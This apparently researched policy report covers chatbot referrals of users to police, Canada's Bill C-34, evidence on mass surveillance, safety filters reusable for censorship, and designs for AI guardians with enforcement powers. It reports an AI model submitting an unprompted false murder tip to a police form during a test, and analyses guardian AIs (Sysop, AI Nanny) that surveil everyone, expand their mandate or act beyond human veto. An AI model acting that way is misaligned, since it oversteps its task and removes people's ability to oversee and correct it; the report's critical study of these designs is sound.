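*The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, describes how Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police in August 2026 over conversations that allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to a police report cited by The San Francisco Standard, the man had claimed to have an AR-15 rifle and suggested that he had Amodei "in his sights". He told the newspaper that he had been joking and did not intend to hurt anyone. Police neither charged nor detained him.

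This was probably a false positive, though his word does not prove it, since a man who had meant the threat might say the same. Mistakes of this kind are hard to count. Meta can have reviewers recheck a removed post, but nobody can find out what a person would have done if the police had not called, so a referral that prevents an attack can look exactly like a false alarm.

These two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that explicit threats are an unreliable guide to danger. The man in San Francisco named a target and a weapon but apparently meant no harm. In Tumbler Ridge, reviewers saw no imminent plan in the account of someone who went on to kill eight people. Fazl Barez, who researches AI safety at the University of Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably distinguish a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. Barez warned that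 if companies set the threshold too low, they could wrongly flag a novelist working out a murder plot.

Anthropic also had a stake in the case. A company may react faster to a threat against its own chief executive than to one against a stranger, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that this happened in an automated test, unrelated to monitoring or reporting users, in which the model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it in October. Police forces that receive machine-written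 tips through public forms will find it harder to spot a carefully considered referral from a company, which is a good reason to give companies a separate channel.

### What companies publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 child-safety reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. OpenAI sent them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes such reports to the police. OpenAI says that in the same period it received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. It does not say how many people it reported to the police over possible violence.

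The figure for child safety is a poor guide to the missing figure for violence. An image of child abuse is itself illegal, so a reviewer only has to recognise what it shows, whereas a report about violence is usually a prediction of what somebody will do.

An example shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose 50 chatbot users are planning a killing and reveal something about it in their conversations, and the company replaces a strict rule for referrals with a flexible one.

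| Rule | People referred | Plotters among them | Plotters missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 25 | 25 | 5% |
| Flexible | 8,000 | 40 | 10 | 0.5% |

Under the flexible rule, the company reports 15 more plotters and 7,485 more innocent people, or about 500 innocent people for each additional plotter. If the police can prevent an attack in only one out of five such cases, the change leads to about 2,500 needless police contacts for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that to stop a school shooting if the police only phoned or had a calm conversation. They might not if armed officers came to the door, since someone would probably get hurt in a few of those visits.

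OpenAI has made a change of this kind, but the public cannot tell how many more referrals to the police it produced. To judge the new rule, outsiders would need the number of referrals before and after the change, and some account of what the police found.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada may soon require companies to publish part of this information. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on 10 June, would impose several duties on chatbot companies, but its chatbot provisions would not require them to report users to the police. If a user expressed an intent to commit suicide, self-harm, or kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available.

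Each company would also have to submit a safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury. It would also have to state how many notifications the company made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The company would have to publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances of the notifications and any other details that could prejudice an investigation.

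The words "if any" mean that a company could comply by reporting that it has no criteria. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* also interprets this part as a duty to publish policies and statistics rather than a duty to act. The public would learn how many reports companies made, a figure OpenAI does not provide. It would not learn what share of those reports were correct unless regulations also required companies to find out what happened to the people they reported.

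The crisis provision is easier to defend than compulsory reporting, because a false alarm does little more than interrupt a conversation. A helpline number could help someone in despair, but a determined killer can ignore it. The bill also covers only chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. That presumably includes ChatGPT but probably excludes specialised tools for designing proteins, which might matter more for biological weapons.

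Parliament has not yet passed the bill. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reported that the bill had gone to the House of Commons heritage committee for at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in mid-November. By 5 December one day of testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

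Much of the debate has been about a separate part of the bill, which would ban social media accounts for children under 16. Geist quotes an opposition member who said that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. Even if the bill passes quickly, the first figures on police notifications are likely to be more than a year away. British Columbia wants stronger measures. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI.

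### Whether reporting should be a legal duty

Van Dort, writing for a University of Minnesota law journal, argues that companies should have to report serious threats. OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent, and it would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the United States. American law allows a provider to disclose messages in an emergency but does not require it to. Whether anyone hears about a credible threat therefore depends on which company's product the person making it uses.

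Van Dort's model is the American law on child abuse material, which requires companies to report what they find and raises the fine with each violation. Under a similar law on violence, companies would report serious threats to a central tipline, which would consult a body of experts who would decide whether to inform the police. Van Dort adds that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

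One weakness of this model is that the child abuse law requires companies to report material they know about, but not to search for it. A heavy fine for failing to report known threats could therefore encourage companies to monitor less, so that they have less to report. That would be a perverse result of a law inspired by Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI found the account in that case by monitoring its users.

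Legislators could solve that problem by requiring companies to monitor conversations, but civil libertarians object to that even more strongly. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far", but also found it hard to dismiss the worry that AI gives people information that could help them commit mass killings. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's legal assessment of the bill, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. A reporting duty would raise the issue of unreasonable search more sharply, because it could give the police private conversations that they would otherwise need legal authority to obtain.

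A duty could also produce too many reports. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* argues that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would give companies every incentive to avoid breaking the rules. If a company could lose that much by missing one killer, and almost nothing by reporting an innocent user, its safest policy would be to report nearly everyone who sounded alarming. Van Dort's experts would then have to sort through many weak reports, and the low base rate would make real threats hard to find among them.

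People might respond by keeping quiet. Someone who has violent thoughts and fears a police visit may stop mentioning those thoughts to a chatbot, and then nobody can notice a warning sign or suggest a crisis line. It is hard to say how common this would be, but it would probably depend on how often people heard of cases like the one in San Francisco and what happened to those involved.

There seems to be a good case for requiring companies to report specific and credible threats to life that they already know about. The false-positive rate is likely to be lower in such cases, and staying silent is hard to justify. The case for compulsory monitoring is much weaker. But the narrow duty to report might not have covered Tumbler Ridge, since OpenAI's reviewers did not think they had found such a threat. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law may not fully resolve cases like it.

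### Who should set the threshold

Each company sets its own threshold for reporting users, whether or not it has the authority to set one, and can change the threshold informally. Two days after meeting with four Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised in a letter to strengthen its criteria further. No legislature voted on the change, and neither the letter nor the company's April 2026 policy statement sets out the structured criteria in full. Most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users live outside Canada and had no say in what the ministers asked for.

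Courts could use negligence cases to set a threshold for reporting users, but they would mostly hear about failures to report. The families of murdered children have strong reason to sue a company that said nothing, while someone who had a brief, unpleasant encounter with a police officer rarely has a claim worth pursuing. If lawsuits were the only pressure on companies, the threshold would probably keep falling.

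Experts are better placed to assess an individual case, and Van Dort is right that companies should not have to decide the hardest cases alone. But expertise cannot settle how many innocent people the police should disturb to prevent one attack. That is a political choice, best made by an elected legislature. The legislature could set the standard in law, limit how long the police may keep a report that leads nowhere, and leave specialists to apply the standard.

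Whoever supervises the system would also need to be independent of the companies and the government. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, testified to the heritage committee in November. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* summarises the group's complaint that the Digital Safety Commission would have less structural independence than Canada's privacy commissioner. OpenMedia wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression, and the Commission to do the same in writing when it reviews their plans. If these assessments covered referrals, someone would have to justify the number of innocent people affected.

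The threshold can be lower for milder responses, such as a call from a counsellor. OpenAI already alerts some parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it was about to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could alert when the user might need support. These alerts suit users who may harm themselves better than users who may harm others, because relatives can be among the targets, as they were in Tumbler Ridge.

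Suspected work on biological weapons needs its own procedure. Most adults can recognise a threat to shoot someone, even if they cannot tell whether it is serious, but few content reviewers or local police officers could tell a dangerous question about virology from an ordinary one. Anthropic found that even close study of technical work often fails to reveal the user's intent. Such referrals should probably go to a specialised agency, as flagged DNA orders will under the new American policy. That agency would need biologists who can speak to the user before anyone sends the police.

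## Mass surveillance

A chatbot company sees only what people type into its own product, while a state can tap cables, demand phone records, put cameras in the street and buy data from brokers. Apart from the law, a shortage of staff used to limit states, because they could record far more than anyone had time to read or watch.

### What AI changes

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, each person says or writes 2,000 words a day by phone and online, which adds up to 20 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute can read 120,000 in an eight-hour shift, so the state would need about 167,000 readers on duty every day. A language model that cost ten cents per million words could process everything for $2,000 a day. Real prices and volumes will differ, but probably not by enough to make reading everything expensive.

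The searches also get better. A keyword search for "bomb" finds messages about bath bombs and misses a plotter who calls the attack "the wedding". A language model can translate a conversation and identify its subject. It can also find things that no keyword would, such as people who are losing faith in the government. Other software can follow one face across thousands of cameras. Because storage is also cheap, an agency can keep its recordings for years and then search them for a new purpose.

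Acting on the results still takes a lot of police time, because officers have to visit suspects in person. Automated reading makes the list of suspects longer without reducing the time needed to investigate each one, so the base-rate problem remains. Most of the evidence on surveillance comes from older systems in which people did much of the searching, but it shows what governments did with the data they obtained.

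### Whether it stops rare attacks

Attacks are too rare for simple before-and-after comparisons to show reliably whether surveillance prevents them. Suppose a country averages ten attacks every 20 years, builds a surveillance system and then suffers five in the next 20. If attacks occur independently and the system had no effect, there would be a 7% chance of five or fewer. Few legislatures would wait 20 years for such weak evidence. The alternative is to examine individual cases and ask what surveillance contributed to each.

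The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US agency with access to classified material, reviewed two programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA). Both became widely known in 2013 through Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. One collected nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. These records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach about a million numbers.

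PCLOB (2014) could not identify "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly it gave investigators more contacts of people they already suspected, or reassured them that a foreign plot had no American connection. The extra contacts largely duplicated the FBI's work. The board recommended ending the programme and deleting the records. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

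Later in 2014 PCLOB was much more favourable about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let the government compel American companies to help it collect the emails and calls of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. Analysts had to pick a particular person or organisation likely to communicate foreign intelligence, and could collect only communications linked to an address or number that the target used. In about 30 of the cases the board reviewed, Section 702 provided the first clue to unknown terrorists or plots. In about 20 more it supported an existing investigation. The cases led to well over 100 arrests, though only about 15 cases had any connection to the United States.

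In September 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States emailed an urgent question about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York, where he and others planned to bomb the subway within the week. The board thought the plot might have succeeded without the tip.

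The intelligence agencies compiled most of these cases and presumably chose good ones. The board also accepted that an ordinary court order might have been enough in some of them, though getting one often took weeks. Still, the board examined both programmes in the same year, and the one that started from particular targets did far better than the one that collected everyone's records, as the base-rate formula predicts. The comparison is imperfect because Section 702 also captured what people said, which the phone records did not. An AI reading every American's email might also have flagged Zazi's messages, along with a great many innocent ones from people such as chemistry students and novelists.

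Ordinary crime is common enough to measure directly. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 76 evaluations of street and building cameras and found about 13% less crime in areas with cameras than in comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks and was not significant for violent crime. Cameras seem to deter people who have something to lose by being seen, such as car thieves, so they would probably do little to deter an attacker who expects to die or does not mind getting caught.

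### The fight over Section 702

The US government says Section 702 supplies information for more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). Agencies use it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. The 60% figure measures how much officials use the information, not how much harm it prevents. The Trump administration has given more specific examples, including a thwarted attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024 (CyberScoop, *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, 2026).

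The main dispute is about warrantless searches for Americans' messages. When an American writes to a foreign target, the government also receives the message, and the FBI can later search the collection for the American's name without a warrant. Supporters of a warrant requirement see this as a way around the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Intelligence agencies reply that warrants would greatly slow urgent investigations.

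Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it did not stop, because court authorisations already in force remain valid until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

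In November, supporters were trying to renew the law before a new Congress with Democratic majorities took over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a proposal by Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who has long campaigned for a warrant requirement, opposed any renewal without major reforms. The matter was still unsettled on 20 November.

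### How people behave when they are watched

Surveillance can affect people whom nobody ever investigates. In its report on phone records, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) expected journalists' sources, advocacy groups and others doing lawful but sensitive work to communicate less or make an effort to hide their contacts. The board gave good reasons to expect this "chilling effect" but did not measure it.

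In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) tried to measure whether awareness of government surveillance deters people from reading about sensitive subjects. He counted monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. He chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method of comparison, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive security subjects did not show the same change.

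The timing is suggestive, but page counts do not show who stopped reading or why. Public interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and Penney had only 14 months of data after the disclosures. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, addressed part of this problem by studying 282 Google search terms in 11 countries and having people rate each term's sensitivity. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. This makes a general loss of interest in the news a less likely explanation, although both studies rely on the same event.

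Newer research has studied places where surveillance is more dangerous. In *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024), Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe who described censoring themselves and becoming wary of others. Interviews can explain why people change their behaviour, which page-view counts cannot, but they do not show how many people do so.

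It is also unclear how long such effects last. Snowden's disclosures were front-page news for months, but people might get used to a permanent system. Or they might become more careful once they realised that a machine was reading everything, which was never true of the phone records. If people avoid reading about terrorism because they fear surveillance, they will be worse at judging what their government does about it. That weakens their capacity for self-government even if the government never misuses the data. It may also make the surveillance less useful, because anyone planning an attack has even more reason to avoid the monitored pages.

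### Whether it keeps to its purpose

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board said it had seen "no trace" of anyone exploiting Section 702 data for illegitimate purposes. In 2023 it reported that improper searches related to civil unrest had "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021, as quoted by the Brennan Center, an American legal institute that has long called for a warrant requirement. Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023) gives a revised count of 2.97 million FBI searches of the data for Americans in 2021.

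This is a clear case of mission creep. Congress had allowed the collection to learn about foreigners, and FBI staff then used it to look up Americans in connection with protests. The misuse may have grown after 2014, or overseers may have become better at finding it. Searches for Americans caused most of the trouble and had the weakest evidence behind them, since the FBI struggled to give the board examples of criminal investigations in which they had been uniquely valuable.

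*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied the relationship between surveillance and protest in China by combining news data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology, and more high-resolution cameras to use with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

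It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced later protests, because places that buy a lot of surveillance differ from places that don't. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually favours unrest led to less of it in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. The companies also released about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it. A government that fears protest thus helps to pay for better surveillance technology, which it can then buy. "Mission creep" may be the wrong term here, since controlling protest was probably part of the purpose from the start, although the same cameras could have been justified to the public as protection against terrorists.

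In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search private messages for images of child abuse and for adults grooming children. Services can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so those searches would have to take place on the user's own device. The proposal raised the question of what would happen if a narrow system were in place and a later government wanted to use it more widely. EU governments dropped the compulsory orders from their negotiating position in November 2025.

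Software can identify known images of child abuse much more reliably than plans for violence. The danger is that someone with control of the list of images could add a protest leaflet, and the software would search for that too. Outsiders could not easily check for this, since nobody can publish a collection of illegal images. Looking for grooming would be riskier still, because software would have to judge the meaning of private conversations.

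### Safeguards that a censor could use

Refusals and filters pose a similar problem. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a major machine learning conference, argue that researchers who make AI models refuse dangerous requests are unintentionally building tools for censors. The techniques work at three stages:

| Stage | What a censor can do | Cost and effort | Reported example |
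|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Remove texts about a subject | Very high | Chinese companies filter training data for politically "problematic" material |
| After training | Reward approved answers and refusals | Moderate to high | China's internet regulator requires 5,000 to 10,000 test prompts that models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
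| During use | Add hidden instructions or filter the answers | Usually low | Changes to the hidden instructions of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok apparently moved its answers towards his political views |

The cheapest ways to control what a model says are also the easiest to reverse, and they sometimes go badly wrong. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led Grok to praise Hitler. Removing information from the training data is expensive, but it keeps the model from learning that information, and it can also affect models from companies that never meant to censor anything. Western models also give censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text.

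A censor could reuse the process behind Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons by changing only the written list of forbidden subjects, for example by replacing "making pathogens spread" with "criticising the president". Improvements that make such a filter harder to trick would also make it harder for dissidents to evade.

Ball and Hackemann reject the conclusion, which some people might draw, that this research should stop, because unprotected models have already contributed to suicides and could help terrorists. The argument for stopping is that adults should be able to ask for any information they like, that Microsoft does not check every Word document for dangerous instructions, and that tricks for getting around a model's safeguards are a kind of insurance for freedom, much as private networks help people evade internet censorship. However, those tricks would also help people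 who want a weapon.

A government can censor AI by banning foreign models, as China has done, but a ban is visible, whereas a model that quietly leaves something out may not arouse suspicion. Ball and Hackemann doubt that constitutions and courts are enough to protect democracies, because the US constitution might even protect a private company that slants its model's answers. They want companies to disclose how they train models, better tests for political suppression that work without the company's cooperation, and enough competing models that people can switch. Competition would help against a biased company, but a state could ban the competitors.

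Competition also makes it harder to keep AI away from a repressive government. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics at home and abroad, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. The operators also used social media platforms' moderation against dissidents by filing abusive complaints about their accounts. OpenAI knew most of this only from what the user wrote, but found online activity consistent with some of it. It discovered the operation through its own surveillance of users.

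### Which limits have worked

Narrow searches have the best record. Most of Section 702's counterterrorism successes came when analysts began with someone they had reason to suspect. Limits on how far a search spreads can matter just as much. The PCLOB recommended that searches of the phone records stop after two steps instead of three. In the example with 100 contacts per number, that would cut the reach of one search from about a million numbers to about 10,000.

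Stricter rules for individual searches also seem to have worked, at least on the FBI's own figures:

| Year | FBI searches of Section 702 data for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.97 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Most of this decline came before Congress tightened the law in 2024. Critics told CyberScoop that many of the law's 56 changes merely confirmed rules the FBI's director had already introduced. That suggests an agency under pressure can restrain itself, but also that a later director could have relaxed the rules if Congress had not put them into law.

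The figures for 2024 are incomplete because the FBI did not count some searches, which shows the weakness of audit logs. FBI staff could use a filter to pick a person from a list of a target's contacts and read that person's messages, but the FBI did not treat this as a search. According to the Brennan Center, nobody recorded the reasons for these searches, obtained the required approvals or audited them. Justice Department overseers learned of the filter in August 2024, and the department later said it had switched the filter off in early 2025. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that most of the uncounted searches would probably have complied with the rules, but he acknowledged that no data exist to prove it.

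*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, puts the FBI's compliance at 98.9%, but that figure covers only searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed. Logs would be more trustworthy if the database recorded every access automatically, whichever tool someone used. AI makes the definition of a search more important. If a model read every message and alerted an agent to the interesting ones, the agent might never type a name, and the official count of searches could fall to zero even as the government examined everyone's messages. The surveillance court has reportedly ruled that using such filters to look for Americans counts as searching. The administration planned to appeal.

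Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after presidents had ordered national security wiretaps on their own authority. Since then, wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence has generally required an individual court order. The process is deliberately slow, but in an emergency the government can start listening immediately and apply to the court within seven days, which partly addresses the complaint about delay. Congress has never imposed a general warrant requirement on searches of data the government already holds under Section 702, so nobody knows how well one would work.

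Court approval protects people much less when it covers a whole programme than when it covers an individual suspect. The surveillance court approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006 after hearing only from the government, and did not publish a legal explanation until 2013. The PCLOB then concluded that the law had never authorised the programme. Judges who had served on the court told the board that they were comfortable hearing only one side about an individual suspect, but would have liked to hear opposing views on new programmes.

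There is less evidence about deletion, partly because outsiders can't easily confirm that an agency has deleted anything. Deletion's advantage over all the other limits is that a later government cannot search deleted records. The NSA kept phone records for five years, and the PCLOB wanted that cut to three even as a temporary measure. Under Section 702, agencies may keep messages of no intelligence value until the normal retention period ends. How long agencies keep data matters more as AI improves, since a recording that was useless when it was made may be easy to exploit a few years later.

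All these limits need someone outside the agency to enforce them. The PCLOB did so in 2014, but it did not function between January 2008 and August 2012, while the phone programme was running. According to Lawfare, its five members agreed in 2023 that Congress should renew and reform Section 702 but disagreed about how. By April 2026 it had one member left. Its staff report that month found that FBI searches for Americans had fallen by about 87% and that over 99.8% of targeting followed the rules, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that the report also raised the concern that the FBI might now be searching too little. This concern is reasonable, but the board had no second member who could dispute it.

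Expiry dates have forced Congress to reconsider Section 702 every few years, and Congress passed the 2024 reforms as part of one renewal. The expiry in June 2026 put less pressure on the government than it might have, because the agencies could keep collecting communications for another nine months.

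## Proposals for an AI guardian with enforcement powers

The FBI staff who looked up protesters in the Section 702 data had authorised access. Some writers hope to avoid such abuses by leaving both detection and enforcement to an AI guardian. Nobody has built one, so the evidence consists of written designs, arguments about them, and tests of current AI models on much smaller tasks.

### Yudkowsky's Sysop

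In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a superintelligent AI, the Sysop, that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He described it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could do what they liked with the matter they owned unless they tried to harm someone. If a man tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error and the laser would not be created. The Sysop would also stop people from taking more than their share of resources, altering others against their will, or creating conscious beings in order to torture them.

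Yudkowsky reached the idea of an AI guardian by considering the alternative, in which each advanced AI runs its own community under its own rules. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressive AI could destroy everyone not protected by another AI. He compares waiting for such an AI to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. As an invented example, if each new AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 63% after 100 AIs and 95% after 300. If defence is easier, a cruel ruler could torture trillions of victims behind defences that nobody can break. A single system underneath all the communities would prevent both outcomes. The argument about attack is weaker if well-behaved AIs would join forces against an aggressor, a possibility he doesn't consider there.

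Yudkowsky says that a friendly AI, not its programmers, would decide whether to have an AI guardian, which he calls a Sysop, based on the likely consequences. The public would not vote on it. The AI would therefore judge the main objection to its own rule, that no single entity can be trusted with power. If it agreed, it would have to leave room for several independent civilisations.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

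In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest guardian, about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. This "Nanny" would protect people from their own technology while they worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots, along with factories, self-driving cars and automated building systems.

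The guardian's built-in goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods. It would also have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to pursue those goals. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

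Under that last rule, the Nanny would predict what people would think instead of holding a vote, so the rule is less democratic than it sounds. The Nanny could act against the wishes of a narrow majority, or of everyone in a country of 50 million, since they make up less than 1% of humanity.

The Nanny would have to give up control within 200 years, a number Goertzel chose for convenience. It would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not to people. If nobody had learned to build a safe successor by then, he suggests people might launch the Nanny again. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would hold back superhuman AI forever.

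Goertzel's argument has five premises: halting technology is impractical; technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage; people are losing the ability to monitor it; a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good future; and a permanent ban on new technology is undesirable. Critics have mostly attacked the claim that a Nanny would be easier to build. The LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the same problems. Goertzel can reply that his Nanny need not keep its goals intact while repeatedly redesigning itself, which he considers the hardest part. But it would still need the right goals from the start, and it would already control the world's robots by the time people discovered a mistake in them.

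*First human upload as AI Nanny* also questions whether anyone could easily control Goertzel's version, and explores using a copy of a human mind running on a computer as the guardian. This guardian would be easier to understand, but it might have the human appetite for power that the other designs are supposed to avoid.

### Authority with limits

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a more constitutional arrangement without recommending it. A superintelligent AI would have authority over one field, such as monitoring risks to human survival or checking treaty compliance. Elected governments would keep all other powers. They would have to renew the AI's mandate regularly, and human institutions could suspend, replace or dissolve it.

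| | Sysop | AI Nanny | Limited authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may observe | In effect everything, including home computers | Online activity and the physical world | Not specified beyond its field |
| What it may forbid | Harming or coercing others, taking more than one's share | Technologies that threaten its goals | Only acts within its field |
| How it enforces | Forbidden acts fail | Robots, vehicles, factories and buildings | Not specified |
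| Who gives it its mandate | The AI's own judgement | One powerful party, or the leading governments together | A constitution, with regular renewal |
| How it ends | No date | Handover to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Human institutions can end it |

Rost assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job, and still finds that the arrangement fails four of six tests. Two of the failures concern the AI's right to rule and people's ability to contest its decisions. The other two are that the range of matters the AI controls would probably grow, and that a single AI would be a single point of failure.

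The guardian's area of authority could grow even if the AI never rebelled. Legislators might keep giving it new duties because it had done the earlier ones well. During a crisis it might successfully exceed its mandate, and governments would then approve what it had done. The boundaries are also vague. A guardian against engineered pandemics would need to investigate natural outbreaks to tell the two apart, and might soon be advising on farms, airports and hospitals. Rost thinks that strict constitutional limits, plans for emergencies and an independent body to settle boundary disputes could help.

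Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), applies Aristotle's classification of governments, which sorts them by how many rule and for whose benefit. A single superintelligence would be a philosopher king if its goals suited humanity and a tyrant if they did not. Inoue expects several competing superintelligences to resemble an oligarchy, and prefers a network in which many AIs, people and organisations depend on one another. The Sysop and the Nanny each rely heavily on having the right goals, since neither has another ruler to correct it. The classification can't show how likely any of these outcomes is.

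Governments have barely started to delegate this kind of power. Inoue mentions that Albania has a minister based on a language model, and that an unsuccessful candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran with an AI bot in 2024.

### One laboratory, three degrees of delegation

An AI could only advise people, act subject to a human veto, or act with no veto possible. Rost's limited authority allows a veto. The Sysop and the Nanny do not, although the Nanny should at least listen to people who think it has misunderstood its goals.

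Suppose a guardian detects an unlicensed laboratory in a country that has never accepted its authority. The laboratory's purchases and electricity use suggest that it is growing large amounts of a virus, but those of a vaccine company avoiding licence fees would look much the same. The guardian estimates a 20% chance that the virus is for a weapon.

**The AI advises.** It sends its evidence to an international health agency and several governments, which can ask for an inspection, offer the country help, impose sanctions or do nothing. If the suspicion is wrong, the result may be some diplomatic embarrassment. But negotiations could take weeks, and the virus might leave the building in ten days.

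Advice can also become hard to refuse. Rost describes a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of an offender's risk but not to let it determine the sentence. Judges can follow that rule because they can assess an offender themselves. A minister who can't follow the guardian's reasoning, and who would be blamed for ignoring a correct warning, may approve whatever it recommends.

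**The AI acts, and people can overrule it.** The guardian blocks the laboratory's payments and deliveries and cuts off its electricity. An international panel then has a day to reverse these measures. Acting first saves time, and the power can be restored, though a vaccine company might lose everything in its freezers. A veto is much less useful if the guardian has already bombed the building. The country that rejected the guardian also has no seat on the panel, so in practice its people cannot overrule the guardian.

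**The AI guardian acts, and nobody can overrule it.** It sends drones to destroy the virus, and the country shoots them down. The guardian must then either give up or use more force against a state that may have powerful weapons of its own.

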